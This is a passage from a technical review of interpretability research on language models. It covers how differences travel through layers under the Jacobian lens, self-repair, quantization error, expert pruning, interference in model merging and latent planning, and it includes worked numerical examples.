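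In the one language model studied, many features at layer 10 met this standard when the prediction started one or four layers earlier. Fewer did as the distance grew, and features in later layers were harder to predict even from nearby layers. Layer 21 was an unexplained exception, with features that were hardest to predict from ten layers earlier and easier to predict from farther back.

Szablewski and Masiak also estimated how many dimensions of the stream take part in linear transport. They used canonical correlations, which pair up directions at the two layers so that each pair is as strongly correlated as possible. If the squared correlations are r₁, r₂ and so on, the effective number of dimensions is

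(r₁ + r₂ + …)² / (r₁² + r₂² + …).

Two perfectly correlated pairs and two uncorrelated pairs give 4/2 = 2. For predicting layer 10, the number was 2,198 using the layer just before it and 1,291 using the layer ten layers earlier.

As a causal check, they replaced the actual stream with the predicted one at 5 of 256 token positions and measured how much the model's text prediction worsened. For distances of less than five layers, the drop in performance was below 1.2% of the drop caused by setting the stream to zero. At ten layers, it was 7.1%. So the fitted matrices preserve most of what the model uses at those positions.

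The labels "carried" and "recomputed" are less reliable. Because T connects each token position only to itself, a feature that attention copied from another token may count as recomputed, even if the copy is perfect. A feature that a later layer builds as a new linear combination of old ones counts as carried. Szablewski and Masiak acknowledge both problems.

A fitted map can also predict ordinary runs well and still be wrong about an intervention. Suppose favourability and a second coordinate always have the same value in the data, and the next layer outputs twice the favourability and ignores the second coordinate. A lightly regularised regression gives each coordinate a weight of 1, which predicts every ordinary run almost perfectly. If someone then raises only the second coordinate, the fitted map predicts a change, but the output stays the same. The Jacobian has weights of 2 and 0, so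 it correctly predicts no change.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study from Anthropic, build a transport map by averaging Jacobians, so it doesn't depend on which activations happen to occur together. For each layer l, they compute

J̄(l) = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_l(t).

The average covers 1,000 text samples, every token position t in each, and every position t′ from t onwards. J̄(l) therefore describes how a small change at layer l typically affects the end of the network, both at the same token and at later ones. To read an activation h, they apply this matrix and then the model's own normalisation, unembedding and softmax:

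lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J̄(l) h)).

The result is a ranked list of tokens that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. If J̄(l) is the identity matrix, the formula becomes the logit lens, an older method that applies the final readout directly to a middle layer. IG-Lens, described earlier, uses the same kind of readout. The logit lens treats a direction at layer 20 as if it would reach the output unchanged, whereas the Jacobian lens is meant to correct for how the layers in between change it.

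Each token also has its own direction at each layer. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes it as the pullback of the token's unembedding vector, which is that vector multiplied by J̄(l)ᵀ. This is the adjoint calculation of the linear recursion, with an averaged Jacobian instead of a single run's Jacobian.

On the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the lens shows the intermediate results in the order a person would compute them. In Claude Opus 4.5, 21 reaches the top rank first, then 42, then the answer, 49, in the last layers.

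### What averaging discards

If the reviewer's name raises the sentiment score in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half, its average effect is zero, so the lens would show nothing even though the name changes the score in every context. Gurnee and colleagues average deliberately because they want directions that generally make a model more likely to say a word, and the effect in a single context also depends on what the model is doing with the concept there.

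Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, work out which directions survive. The strength of a direction in the averaged map is the product of three numbers:

- its magnitude, which is the average size of its effect over contexts and later tokens
- its lag coherence, the fraction left after averaging over later tokens within each context
- its context coherence, the fraction of that which is left after averaging over contexts.

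In an example with two contexts and two later tokens, the effects are 4 and 2 in the first context and 2 and −4 in the second. Their average size is 3. Averaging within each context gives 3 and −1, whose average size is 2, so the lag coherence is 2/3. Averaging 3 and −1 across contexts gives 1, which is half of 2, so the context coherence is 1/2. The lens registers 3 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1, a third of the average effect size. The order of averaging does not change this product, but it can change the two coherences.

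A topic that runs through a whole document is likely to survive, while grammatical information that changes with every word is not. Ostrow and colleagues propose variants of the lens that favour influences that alternate from token to token. They also measured all three numbers in four open models, on text they had not used to compute the lens. The leading directions of the lens were consistently more coherent than random ones.

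The averaged map can also behave unlike the transport in any individual run. For instance, two successive layers might each multiply a difference by 2 in the same half of all contexts and by 0 in the rest. Together they multiply it by either 4 or 0, with an average of 2, but each layer's own average is 1, so the product of the averages is 1. Jacobians from one run combine exactly by multiplication, but averaged Jacobians generally don't. The Jacobian lens therefore doesn't explain how one particular output came about, and the sum of its readings at different layers has no meaning.

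### Swapping one concept for another

Gurnee and colleagues tested the lens by changing activations along its directions. They measured how strongly an activation contained the directions for two tokens, exchanged the two amounts, and left everything perpendicular to both directions unchanged. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" at middle layers. Swapping "spider" with "ant" changed the top answer from 8 to 6, although neither animal is named in the prompt or the answer.

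On 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step like this one, swapping the intermediate produced the matching new answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediates took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by about 17% of the network's depth. If the first swap worked only because the "spider" direction contained some of the direction for "8", both swaps should work at the same depth.

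They also derived a representation of the intermediate without the lens, from average activations on prompts that imply the same concept. A combination of 25 lens directions typically explained only about 10–15% of this representation's variance. But swapping that part changed the answer on 61% of 90 prompts, while swapping the much larger remainder changed it on 28%. The size of a difference in the stream is evidently a poor guide to how much of it the later layers use.

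A broader test swapped items such as countries, months and numbers in prompts that each asked for one fact about the item. The expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 cases, and doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Failures were most common when the lens had shown the original concept only weakly. Swaps of number words did badly, perhaps because the model's representation of small numbers doesn't line up with the directions for the corresponding tokens.

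A concept can appear clearly in the lens without driving the output. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a Spanish passage and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French" while the model read the question. The swap changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but the model still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. "Spanish" had appeared in the lens about equally often in both tasks, so only the intervention revealed the difference.

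These swaps act at many token positions and often at many layers at once. They are strong evidence that the model uses the directions. Unlike Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez's experiments, they don't show how a single injected difference travels, because the experimenter injects the difference again at each layer.

Anthropic also published commentaries on the study by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. In one commentary, Neel Nanda independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' internal features, has since added lenses for ten more models from the Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen families.

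### The logit lens on GPT-2

The Jacobian lens has been worse than the logit lens at predicting GPT-2's output. One set of tests compared how highly each lens ranked the model's most probable next token. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Computing the average from 150 text samples instead of 30 made little difference.

In a separate test on GPT-2 medium, the averaged Jacobian gave too much weight to grammar and punctuation. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix, which moves the method towards the logit lens, improved its predictions at every layer. At layer 12, the mixture slightly outperformed the logit lens.

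The original study also found that, in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens predicted the next token less well than the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues call this "a feature rather than a defect", because they want to see intermediate steps, not an early guess at the output. They also compare it with the tuned lens, which fits a map at each layer to match the model's final prediction. On a question whose answer is the colour of Mars, the tuned lens shows "red" from layer 38 on their 0–100 scale, while the Jacobian lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red".

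They also compared the three methods on six sets of prompts with known but unspoken intermediate concepts. The Jacobian lens ranked these concepts highest on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. On two-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's directions changed the model's output about twice as much as removing those of either other lens. In their survey, Barez and colleagues similarly distinguish the logit and tuned lenses, which mainly estimate the next token, from the Jacobian lens, which describes how a representation influences outputs.

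This answers the next-token result well but doesn't fully cover the other one. In GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens was also worse at predicting each of the five tokens after the next one, even though its average includes effects on later tokens. Influence still differs from prediction, because a concept can make a word more likely while the word remains unlikely. The GPT-2 tests didn't look for unspoken intermediates, so they don't show whether the lens can find them in models that small.

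### Differences that later layers remove

An injected difference doesn't always survive. Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's name in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. In early layers, the residual stream moved from one country's representation towards the other's roughly in proportion to the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the network, it stayed close to one country's representation until the mixture reached a threshold, then switched to the other's.

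When a small amount of the second country is mixed in, later layers therefore remove most of it. Near the threshold, though, an equally small change can flip the whole representation. A single linear map can't describe both cases, and a Jacobian taken at one end of the mixture would predict almost no effect from moving to the other end.

### Self-repair

When an experimenter removes a component's output, other components can partly compensate, an effect called self-repair. The 2023 study *The Hydra Effect* reports this for deleted layers.

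In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied individual attention heads on ordinary text and found self-repair in several families of models. The repair was incomplete and varied widely between prompts, sometimes exceeding the head's lost effect. They traced some of it to the final normalisation and some to small sets of neurons.

In a small example, compensation makes an attention head's total effect differ from its direct effect. The head writes 2 along the direction of the correct answer. A backup head writes 1 − x along the same direction when the first head's output x is below 1, and nothing otherwise. A late MLP then subtracts a quarter of the two heads' combined output.

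| | Intact run | First head removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First head | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Backup head | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Late MLP | −0.5 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Logit difference | 1.5 | 0.75 | −0.75 |

The first head's direct effect is 2, but removing it lowers the output by only 0.75. The removal is a source of −2, and the later components' responses add back 1.25 during transport.

The Jacobian includes the MLP's compensation because the MLP responds in proportion to its input. It omits the backup head's compensation because that head is inactive in the intact run and stays inactive after any small change. The gradient with respect to the first head's output is 0.75, which predicts a loss of 1.5 for complete removal, twice the true loss. Reducing the first head's output from 2 to 1 causes the full loss of 0.75, and reducing it further from 1 to 0 causes no additional loss.

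Normalisation can compensate for a removed component even when no other component changes its output. Suppose two heads write 2 and 1 along the output direction, and the rest of the stream adds 4 at right angles to it. The stream has length 5, and dividing by that length gives a reading of 3/5 = 0.6. Removing the first head reduces the length to 4.12 and the reading to 0.24. The reading falls by 0.36, whereas the direct effect with the scale held fixed is 0.4. Dividing by the smaller length therefore offsets about a tenth of the direct effect.

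More recent work suggests that some compensation comes from cancellation that also happens in ordinary runs, rather than from a special response to damage. Patrawala and colleagues found in 2026 that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other in ordinary runs, and Chen, Beyer and colleagues saw a similar cancellation of errors from low-precision weights. A layer that usually subtracts part of what it receives will subtract less when it receives less, as the MLP does in the table. Backup heads that switch on need a different explanation, because their effect is absent from the intact run.

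Experimenters can separate these routes by holding some later activations at their values from the intact run. In the example, removing the first head while holding the backup head at 0 lowers the output by 1.5, so the backup head restores 0.75 after the MLP reduces its contribution by a quarter. Gurnee and colleagues used this technique on the 28% of prompts where swapping the part of a concept outside the lens directions had changed the answer. When they held the concept's lens directions at their original values throughout the network, the success rate fell to 6%. Most of the effect had come from later layers rebuilding the new concept along the lens directions, so a difference erased at one layer can return at another.

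## Experiments that alter the model and keep the input fixed

Rounding a network's numbers, removing some of its parts or merging it with another network can change its output even when the input stays the same. The original and altered runs start from identical embeddings, so there is no input difference to transport, but every layer can add its own source.

### Rounding errors

Computers often run language models with 16-bit numbers, which are faster to process than 32-bit numbers but less precise. Baek (2026), in *Numerical Fragility in Transformers*, follows the resulting errors from layer to layer. Let E(l) be the difference between the low-precision residual stream and the exact one after layer l. To first order, and with E(0) = 0,

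E(l) = (I + F(l)) E(l−1) + D(l).

This is the same linear recursion for differences. The transport is I + F(l), the identity matrix plus the Jacobian of what the layer adds to the stream. The source D(l) is the rounding error that the layer's own arithmetic introduces.

Calculating D(l) would require the exact run, which is what low precision is meant to avoid. Baek therefore derives a limit on the size of the final error. Let ε be the relative precision of the number format, ε m(l) a limit on the length of D(l), and ρ(k) the largest factor by which F(k) can stretch a vector. Then, to first order, the length of E(L) is at most

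ε × the sum over all layers l of m(l) × (1 + ρ(l+1)) × … × (1 + ρ(L)).

This formula has the same structure as the recursion but ignores directions. Suppose the stream has one coordinate and a layer makes an error of 0.4. The next layer has F = −0.5 and makes an error of −0.1. The recursion gives 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.1, while the limit is 1.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.7. The limit uses only the size of F, so it counts a layer that halves the inherited error as increasing it by half.

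Baek estimates m and ρ from the low-precision run alone, and warns that these estimates are "not online certificates of exact mismatch". In 18 runs of GPT-2, the predicted error had an average correlation of 0.37 with the measured error, compared with 0.21 without the transport factors. Including these factors improved the prediction in 17 of the 18 runs, but a correlation of 0.37 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the error.

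Baek also tested the predicted contributions of individual layers by switching one layer at a time to 32-bit arithmetic and measuring how much the final error fell. The average rank correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.36. The predictions ordered pairs of layers correctly 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Even this modest accuracy can help decide which layers to protect. In a training experiment, a controller used the predictions to choose which layers' normalisation to make more stable. The largest relative error averaged 0.0031, compared with 0.0085 when a controller with the same budget chose layers at random.

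### Pruned experts

A mixture-of-experts model has many small networks, called experts, in each layer. A router sends each token to a few of them and takes a weighted average of their outputs. Removing experts saves memory, and Yang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *SPARE*, use a similar recursion to decide how many to remove from each layer. If e(l) is the length of the difference between the original and pruned models' streams before layer l, then, leaving out a constant scaling factor,

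e(l+1) ≤ (1 + c(l)) e(l) + s(l).

The number c(l) is an upper bound on how much the pruned layer's addition can enlarge a difference in its input. The source s(l) is the change that pruning makes to the layer's output when its input is the original model's state. The altered layers carry the sources to the output, as in the top-down telescoping sum, so the inequality also holds for large changes.

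The source depends on how much router weight a token loses when an expert is removed. Suppose a token gives weights of 0.7 and 0.3 to two experts. If the first is removed, the router replaces it with another expert. Yang and colleagues prove that the absolute changes in the weights add up to exactly twice the lost weight, here 1.4, so the layer's output can change by at most 1.4 times the upper bound on the size of an expert's output.

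If experts are removed at random, a token loses the same weight on average whether its routing is concentrated or even. But concentrated routing makes very large losses more likely, and the limit depends on the square of the loss. Yang and colleagues therefore remove more experts from layers with even routing.

To test this rule, they pruned one layer at a time in two models and measured how much the output probabilities changed. The correlation between this change and the concentration of the layer's routing ranged from 0.26 to 0.45. They therefore use concentration only to rank layers, not to predict any single layer's error.

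The ranking was still useful. Using it to remove half the experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B gave an average accuracy of 63.8% on eight tasks, compared with 57.2% when the same number was removed from every layer. With two other ways of choosing experts within a layer, the gains were only 0.9 and 2.3 points.

Transport contributed little to this result. Calculating c(l) is impractical in a large model, so Yang and colleagues used the similarity between each later layer's input and output as a substitute. Accuracy was already 63.2% without this substitute, and they had chosen the substitute's strength using the same eight tasks.

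### What a bound leaves out

These inequalities give upper bounds on the error, whereas an account adds up to the error that actually occurred. A bound can be far larger than the actual error when errors cancel. In the 4-bit copy of Qwen3-32B that Chen and colleagues studied, cancellation between new and inherited errors removed 50.2% of the growth in squared error that the new errors alone would have caused over the first 48 layers.

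This cancellation develops during training. In a randomly initialised version of the same network, it was at most 0.16% at any layer, and the final error was 5.5 times as large, although rounding distorted the weights by almost the same relative amount. In layers 17 to 48 of the trained network, Chen and colleagues then turned each layer's error perpendicular to the inherited error while keeping its size the same. This removed the cancellation in those layers, which a bound based only on lengths does not account for, and made the final relative error 2.94 times as large.

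The sources also depend on the input, even when the altered weights are fixed. In *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) measure the ratio of signal to error in each module's output. They split its logarithm exactly into three terms: the relative accuracy of the rounded weights, the strength of the signal for a given task, and how strongly the task's activations amplify the weight error (which enters with a minus sign). Lower precision mainly affects the first term, while switching tasks affects only the other two.

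Zhou and colleagues found that larger models both introduce smaller errors and amplify them less. With 3-bit weights, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model kept 30.6% of its performance above chance, and the 14-billion-parameter model kept 87.9%. Ranking models by the signal-to-error ratio of typical channels gave the correct order of performance for about 88% of pairs of different-sized models. Ranking them by the ratio of total signal to total error across the network gave the correct order for 47.7%, no better than guessing.

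Researchers with access to both versions of a model can measure the sources directly. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) does this to find bugs in programs that spread training over many processors. It gives each module in the suspect program the same input as its counterpart in a trusted one, so that no error carries over from other modules. Any remaining difference beyond ordinary rounding is a sign that the module itself has a bug.

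In one case, the bug was in the embedding step. Its error was obvious in the first few layers, but the later layers, which were correct, absorbed much of it. The error reached about 100 times the relative precision of the number format, while ordinary rounding errors were about the size of that precision. Jiang and colleagues' method detected the bug in one step and 54 seconds, while the training loss took more than 4,000 steps to differ by 3%.

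### Merging two fine-tuned models

Developers can combine two fine-tuned versions of a model by adding both sets of weight changes to the original weights. The merged model often has both skills, but sometimes its performance collapses. A common explanation is that the two changes interfere with each other. Researchers often measure this interference as the difference between the changes' combined effect and the sum of their separate effects. Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, tracks this difference layer by layer and tests whether it causes the collapse. Zhu fixed 81 predictions before collecting the data for them and reports the results, including the predictions that failed.

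The method uses four runs on the same prompt: the original model, the model with change A, the model with change B, and the merged model. Call their states before a given layer h_0, h_A, h_B and h_AB. The cross-term is

C = h_AB − h_A − h_B + h_0.

If a coordinate is 1 in the original model, 1.1 with A and 1.2 with B, adding the separate effects predicts 1.3 for the merged model. If the actual value is 1.35, the cross-term, or interaction, is 0.05. Zhu keeps this term separate instead of dividing it between A and B.

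To see how the next layer changes the cross-term, let h* = h_A + h_B − h_0 be the additive prediction, 1.3 in the example, and let F_0, F_A, F_B and F_AB be the four versions of the layer. The cross-term after the layer is exactly G + T + M, where

G = F_AB(h*) − F_A(h*) − F_B(h*) + F_0(h*)

T = F_AB(h_AB) − F_AB(h*)

M = [F_A(h*) − F_A(h_A)] + [F_B(h*) − F_B(h_B)] − [F_0(h*) − F_0(h_0)].

G is the generated part, which the layer would create even if all four versions received the same state. T is the transported part, the effect of the cross-term that the merged model already had. M is the mismatch part, which arises because the other three runs aren't at h*.

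Suppose the layer multiplies its input by 2 in the original model, 2.1 with A, 2.2 with B and 2.3 in the merged model. Its outputs are 2, 2.31, 2.64 and 3.105, so the new cross-term is 0.155. The generated part, G, is zero, since 2.3 − 2.1 − 2.2 + 2 = 0. The transported part is 2.3 × 0.05 = 0.115, and the mismatch, M, is the remaining 0.04. Half of the mismatch comes from A's weight change acting on B's change to the state (0.1 × 0.2), and half from B's weight change acting on A's change to the state (0.2 × 0.1). G and M both arise at this layer, so together they make up the cross-term's source.

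### How much is transported

Zhu's main experiments used the 28-layer model Qwen2.5-1.5B with LoRA adapters, which are compact sets of weight changes, for tasks such as coding, mathematics and safety. Zhu split the change at each layer into transported and new parts at the last token of the prompt, using two pairs of tasks, six sets of prompts and three training seeds. The transported part made up about 69% of the flux, which is the combined size of the two parts at each layer.

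In the second half of the network, the transported part had a typical size of 0.32 and the new part 0.14. Transport through each of these layers enlarged the cross-term by a factor of 1.08 on average, which would nearly triple it over 14 layers. The transport share depends somewhat on the measure, and with squared lengths it was 83–89% on the coding prompts. The transported and new parts were almost perpendicular, so cancellation between them did little to distort either figure. Llama-3.2-1B gave similar results, with a transport share of 65% and a factor of 1.14.

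### Rounding noise in the measurement

A cross-term is a small difference between much larger numbers, so rounding error can easily exceed it. If the four values are 1.000, 1.102, 1.203 and 1.306, their cross-term is 0.001. Rounding the values to two decimal places gives 1.00, 1.10, 1.20 and 1.31, whose cross-term is 0.01, ten times too large.

Zhu first measured the generated part with the 16-bit numbers used in training. Its average size stayed between 0.0101 and 0.0116 for every pair of tasks and set of prompts, which made it look like a universal property of merging. Zhu then recalculated it from the same states with 32-bit arithmetic. The typical size fell to 14% of the earlier value for one pair of tasks and 23% for the other, and the new vectors pointed in largely different directions from the old ones. Zhu concludes that 75–90% of the apparent local generation was rounding noise.

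The noise had looked universal because it didn't depend on the task. In 32-bit arithmetic, the largest average was 3.4 times the smallest. The 69% figure for transport also comes from 32-bit calculations.

Some natural checks can't detect this problem. One is to use the same model for all four runs, which makes the cross-term exactly zero because identical rounding errors cancel. Another is to check that the parts add up. Zhu's first version of the split defined everything other than G as the remainder, so the sum was exact even though most of G was noise.

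### A term that grows back

Zhu also erased the cross-term at one layer by replacing the merged model's state there with h*, leaving the other three runs unchanged. Zhu had predicted that 30–95% of the cross-term's original size would return by the end of the network. After erasure at layer 8, about 99% returned, in almost exactly the original direction. After erasure at layer 14, 94% returned, and after erasure at layer 20, 84% did.

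This is compatible with a transport share of 69%, because a layer can inherit most of its cross-term from the layer just before it even if very little comes from much earlier layers. If all the parts pointed the same way and each layer inherited 69% of its cross-term, about 2% would come from more than ten layers earlier. After an early erasure, the later layers' own generated and mismatch parts are enough to rebuild nearly everything.

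However, the merged model's state does not return to its original path. Because the other three runs are unchanged, any change in the final cross-term equals the change in the merged model's final state. For a cross-term with 99% of its original length and a cosine of 0.99 with its original direction, this change is about 14% of the original length. The change is relatively small only because the cross-term grows so much on the way to the output. In a separate test with vectors inserted at layers 8, 14 and 20, the final deviations were 1.1 to 3.1 times as long as the inserted vectors. The regrowth also differs from self-repair because it restores a difference between four runs, not a component's lost effect on the output.

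Erasing the cross-term in late layers does affect the output. Zhu measures this with an interference ratio, which divides the distance between the merged model's next-token probabilities and those predicted by adding the separate effects on the logits by the distance between the merged and original models' probabilities. For a merge of coding and safety, erasure lowered the ratio by roughly 19%, averaged over five layers. Almost all of the effect came from the later layers, where too little of the network remained to rebuild the cross-term. Using vectors of the same length perpendicular to the cross-term raised the ratio instead. So the cross-term helps determine how far the merged output departs from the sum of the separate effects.

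### The collapse remains

Merging two tasks at normal strength did almost no harm, so there was nothing to repair, and Zhu instead merged six tasks at 1.5 times normal strength. The score on coding prompts fell from about 0.9 for the coding model alone to 0.40, 0.19 and 0.67 in the three seeds.

Erasing the entire six-way cross-term at layer 25 left all three scores unchanged, although the erased vector was about twice as long as the state. Adding the vector instead of subtracting it lowered the score of 0.40 to 0 and the score of 0.67 to 0.22. Zhu had required a repair to recover at least 25% of the lost performance, and erasure failed this test at layers 14, 20 and 25. The study's most important result is that removing the cross-term did not repair the behaviour it was supposed to explain, even though Zhu could track it exactly and show that it affected the output.

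One objection is that erasure might remove a harmful component but do equal damage by pushing the state somewhere unusual. If so, the benefit should outweigh the damage at small doses, because the benefit grows in proportion to the dose and the damage grows with its square. Zhu tried doses from 10% to 100% to test this. At layer 25, the likelihood of the coding model's answers barely changed at any dose. At layer 14, two seeds improved slightly at small doses, by at most a few per cent of the loss.

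Another objection is that erasing the cross-term once, at the end of the prompt, might not be enough, because it forms again at every new token. Zhu held the merged model at the additive prediction at every token, in up to three late layers at once. This recovered 27% of the lost performance in one seed and made the other two worse. The scores were 0.25 to 0.39, so the merged model was still collapsed even without the cross-term at those layers.

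Zhu repeated the single erasure in Qwen2.5-7B, with three tasks at twice normal strength and standard benchmarks for mathematics and coding. The erasure recovered at most 4% of the lost performance. However, only one of the three seeds met Zhu's criterion for a collapse, a drop of at least 25%. In the other two, performance dropped by 23% and just under 25%.

Two results don't fit the overall pattern. In the six-task merge, erasure at layer 8 recovered about a third of the lost performance in two seeds but made performance much worse in the other. Zhu had excluded this layer from the main test, expecting the cross-term to grow back. When Zhu moved the state only a quarter of the way to the additive prediction at every token, the coding score rose in all three seeds, by 0.24, 0.10 and 0.01, but the likelihood of the coding model's answers fell in all three. Zhu has no explanation for this,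 so a partial benefit from weaker erasure remains possible.

Zhu attributes the collapse to the separate weight changes themselves. Suppose a model works as long as some coordinate stays below 5, and each of six tasks raises it by 1. Together they raise it from 0 to 6 and the model fails, even though the effects add exactly and the cross-term is zero. Reducing the strength of the weight changes helps. In the 7-billion-parameter model, in the seed that met the criterion, the average drop in the coding score was 30.2% at twice normal strength, 14.7% at 1.5 times and 10.5% at normal strength. This supports Zhu's explanation, but changing the strength also changes the cross-term, so the erasure experiments are needed to separate the two.

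The evidence covers three models, one type of adapter (rank-16 LoRA) and three training seeds, and Zhu tested repairing a collapse in only two of the models. If an effect had no consistent direction, all three seeds would still agree with a predicted direction one time in eight. The coding test for the smaller model can detect a collapse but not finer differences in skill, since the original model scored slightly higher than the model fine-tuned for coding. The failed repairs are convincing for these merges, but merges of fully fine-tuned models could behave differently.

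### Measures that favour the wrong model

If the cross-term doesn't cause the collapse, measuring it may not help in choosing a merging method. Zhu compared four methods on the six-task merge. Task arithmetic adds the weight changes, and trimming keeps only the largest 20% of them. TIES also trims, then resolves conflicts where some changes would raise a weight and others would lower it. DARE drops 90% of the changes at random and scales up the rest.

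| Method | Coding score | Interference ratio | Distance from the single-task models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIES | 0.84 | 0.93 | 26.7 |
| Trimming | 0.73 | 0.77 | 31.2 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.42 | 0.64 | 38.1 |
| DARE | 0.18 | 0.68 | 44.7 |

The best method had the highest interference ratio. Much of the variation in the ratio came from using a different additive prediction for each method. With the same prediction for all four, the ratios differed by at most 0.015 in any seed. The average distance between the merged model's internal states and those of the models fine-tuned for each task (last column) ranked all four methods correctly.

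In the 7-billion-parameter model, the ratio no longer favoured the worst methods. The distance measure again ranked all four methods correctly on both benchmarks, in the one seed that met the collapse criterion.

The ratio can also fall when the interference does not. In a merge of two tasks, putting the same coding prompts into an instruction template reduced the ratio about twentyfold, while the generated part inside the network rose by 66–84%. The template made the ratio's denominator, the distance between the merged and original models' outputs, about 13 times as large.

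*Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) defines interference differently, as the variance across models of the change in each weight. Computing it takes about two minutes of processor time for a 7-billion-parameter model and requires no prompts. But two identical weight changes have zero interference by this definition, even if adding both would change the model too much.

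## What layer-wise accounts have shown about particular behaviours

Three studies from 2025 and 2026 used layer-wise accounts to examine whether language models plan their words ahead, what attention and MLPs each do, and when an answer departs from the documents it should rely on. These accounts take much more work than an attribution to the input, so they are worthwhile only if they show something that input scores can't.

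### Planning a word ahead

The sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an accountant". A model needs some information about the next noun to choose "an" over "a". An input attribution would probably give "financial records" a high score, but the score could be the same whether the model first selects "accountant" or has merely learned to write "an" after such phrases.

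Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for this difference in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They count a model as planning only if its internal representation of a later word causes it both to write that word (forward planning) and to write a lead-up that fits it (backward planning).

Being able to predict a future word from a model's activations doesn't show that those activations determine the word. In one test, researchers trained a small classifier to predict which animal a model would mention in its next sentence. For Llama-3 8B, the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was between 0.6 and 0.7 at nearly all layers. But when the researchers replaced all the activations at the prompt's last token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal, the model switched to that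 animal in fewer than 10% of cases.

The main experiment used 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 105 called for "an". The two smallest models always wrote "a". Larger models did better, but only the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

Hanna and Ameisen then built attribution graphs, using a separate transcoder for each layer. In a typical graph for the largest model, features for accounting activated features that promote "an". A larger share of the influence on the output passed through such planning features when models correctly wrote "an" than when they wrongly wrote "a". The share was small in both cases, probably because much of the graph concerns the need for an article, whether "a" or "an".

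Interventions tested the mechanism that the graphs suggested. Setting the planning features to zero made the correct article less likely, but only when it was "an". Multiplying them by five in examples that a model had got wrong made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help.

Hanna and Ameisen also tested a simpler explanation, that the vector an accounting feature writes happens to point towards "an" at the output and raises its logit directly. They changed the planning features again while freezing all others. The effects became much weaker, and multiplying the features now did harm as often as good. Most of the influence must therefore pass through later features, which an input attribution could not have shown.

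The results were similar when models had to choose between "is" and "are" before a number. Small models produced phrases such as "there are 1 dog", so they could work out the number but did not use it to choose the verb. With the Spanish articles "el" and "la", however, the graphs contained few planning features, and changing those features had little effect.

Rhyming couplets require planning over a longer distance. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features at the end of a couplet's first line and boosted those of another rhyme. The largest model then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This is good evidence of forward planning, since the model rhymed correctly only about 60% of the time without intervention.

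To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from the original and altered second lines, then had the model complete each line while still steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced that rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the altered lead-up made the new rhyme no more likely than the original did. In a further test, they steered models towards particular words in ordinary stories. Even in the largest model, only about 10% of the outputs were coherent, contained the word and had a lead-up adapted to it.

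The couplets also depend on a step that attribution graphs leave out because they treat attention as fixed. Near the end of the second line, certain features make attention heads attend to the end of the first line, where the rhyme features are. In intervention experiments on couplets that the models had rhymed correctly, suppressing the features that direct attention reduced the rhyming rate to below 20% in all but the smallest model. Redirecting the attention of just five heads also reduced the rate substantially, though by less.

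### Attention and MLPs over depth

Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026), in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, propose that attention mainly selects the general direction of a prediction by combining information across positions, while MLPs mainly refine and stabilise it at each position. Input attributions can't test this because they don't score parts of the network.

Nishikawa and colleagues studied Pythia-410M, a 24-layer model in which each layer adds an attention output and an MLP output to the residual stream. Their account splits each layer's contribution into these two parts, and the split is exact because of the model's design. All the evidence about what the two parts do comes from interventions. The researchers suppressed one of the parts from layer k to the last layer, varied k from 0 to 23, and measured how much the model's predictions changed.

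In one experiment, researchers suppressed attention at every position except the last in the prompt "While neural networks excel at pattern recognition, symbolic methods" and examined the model's next-token predictions at "recognition" and "symbolic". One measure was entropy, which is higher when the probability is spread over more tokens. At "recognition", suppressing attention from layer 1 onwards changed the entropy by 7.77, whereas suppressing it only in layer 23 changed it by 0.20.

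Nishikawa and colleagues interpret the smaller changes at later starting layers as a sign that the prediction depends less on attention by then. But starting later also removes fewer attention outputs, so smaller changes are to be expected even if every layer's attention matters equally. The effects also vary by measure. At "symbolic", suppressing attention in all layers changed the gap between the two highest logits by only 0.008 but the entropy by 3.84. The researchers set no threshold for counting a prediction as unchanged, so they report no layer at which a prediction settles.

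Each of these runs suppresses attention in one more layer than the next, so the differences between neighbouring runs add up exactly to the effect of suppressing it in every layer. At "recognition", the total effect on entropy is +1.27. Layer 0 contributes −6.50, layer 1 contributes +2.64, layer 2 contributes +4.29 and all later layers together contribute +0.85. Layer 0's share is so large because it measures the layer's effect when attention is already missing from the other 23, so it is weak evidence of the layer's role in an ordinary run.

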